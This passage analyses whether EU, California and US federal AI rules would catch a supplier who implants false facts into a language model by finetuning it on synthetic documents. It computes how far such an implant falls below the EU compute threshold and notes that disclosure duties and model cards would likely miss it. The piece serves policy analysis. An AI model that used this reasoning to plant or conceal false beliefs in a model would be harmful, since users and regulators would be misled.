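The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A company that puts such a model on the market must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are partly exempt, but their providers must still publish the summary. Someone who modifies another company's model can become subject to the same duties, but only for the modification. A finetuner would then have to add its new data sources to the documentation.

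Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A narrow implant comes nowhere near that. A standard estimate of training compute is

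$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta reports training Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations. One of Slocum and colleagues' SDF runs used about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all.

| | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of Llama 3.3 70B | 15 trillion | $6.3\times10^{24}$ |
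| One third of that | 5 trillion | $2.1\times10^{24}$ |
| One SDF run | 20 million | $8.4\times10^{18}$ |

The SDF run used about 250,000 times less computing than the threshold. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because training only an adapter takes less computing than the formula assumes. At $16 to $80 for each set of documents, a supplier would have to spend $4 million to $20 million on invented text before the test applied. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For ordinary general-purpose models, this is one third of $10^{23}$ operations, about 4,000 times more than the SDF run.

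The threshold reasonably spares small companies from paperwork meant for model developers, but it is a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with a model's facts, because tampering takes so little training. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which can include medical software, will require more of suppliers once they take effect.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026 and has no compute threshold. Developers of generative AI that the public can use must post a summary of their training data on their websites, including its sources or owners, its general type and size, and whether they used synthetic data. The law covers finetuning that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, but a supplier might argue that one false drug history isn't a material change. Even if the law applied, "synthetic documents about neurological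 drugs" could be an acceptable entry, and the supplier wouldn't have to publish the documents themselves. The law also doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so it doesn't cover a tool made only for them.

US federal purchasing rules focus more on a model's outputs. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy language models that answer factual questions truthfully. It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. Vendors can generally meet the disclosure requirement without handing over their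 weights.

Deliberately implanting a false claim about a committee vote would violate the truthfulness principle, even if the claim had nothing to do with ideology. The order calls for contract terms that let an agency cancel over a violation and charge the vendor for removing the system. To use those terms, the agency would have to discover the false claim, and the vendor is unlikely to mention it in the model card.
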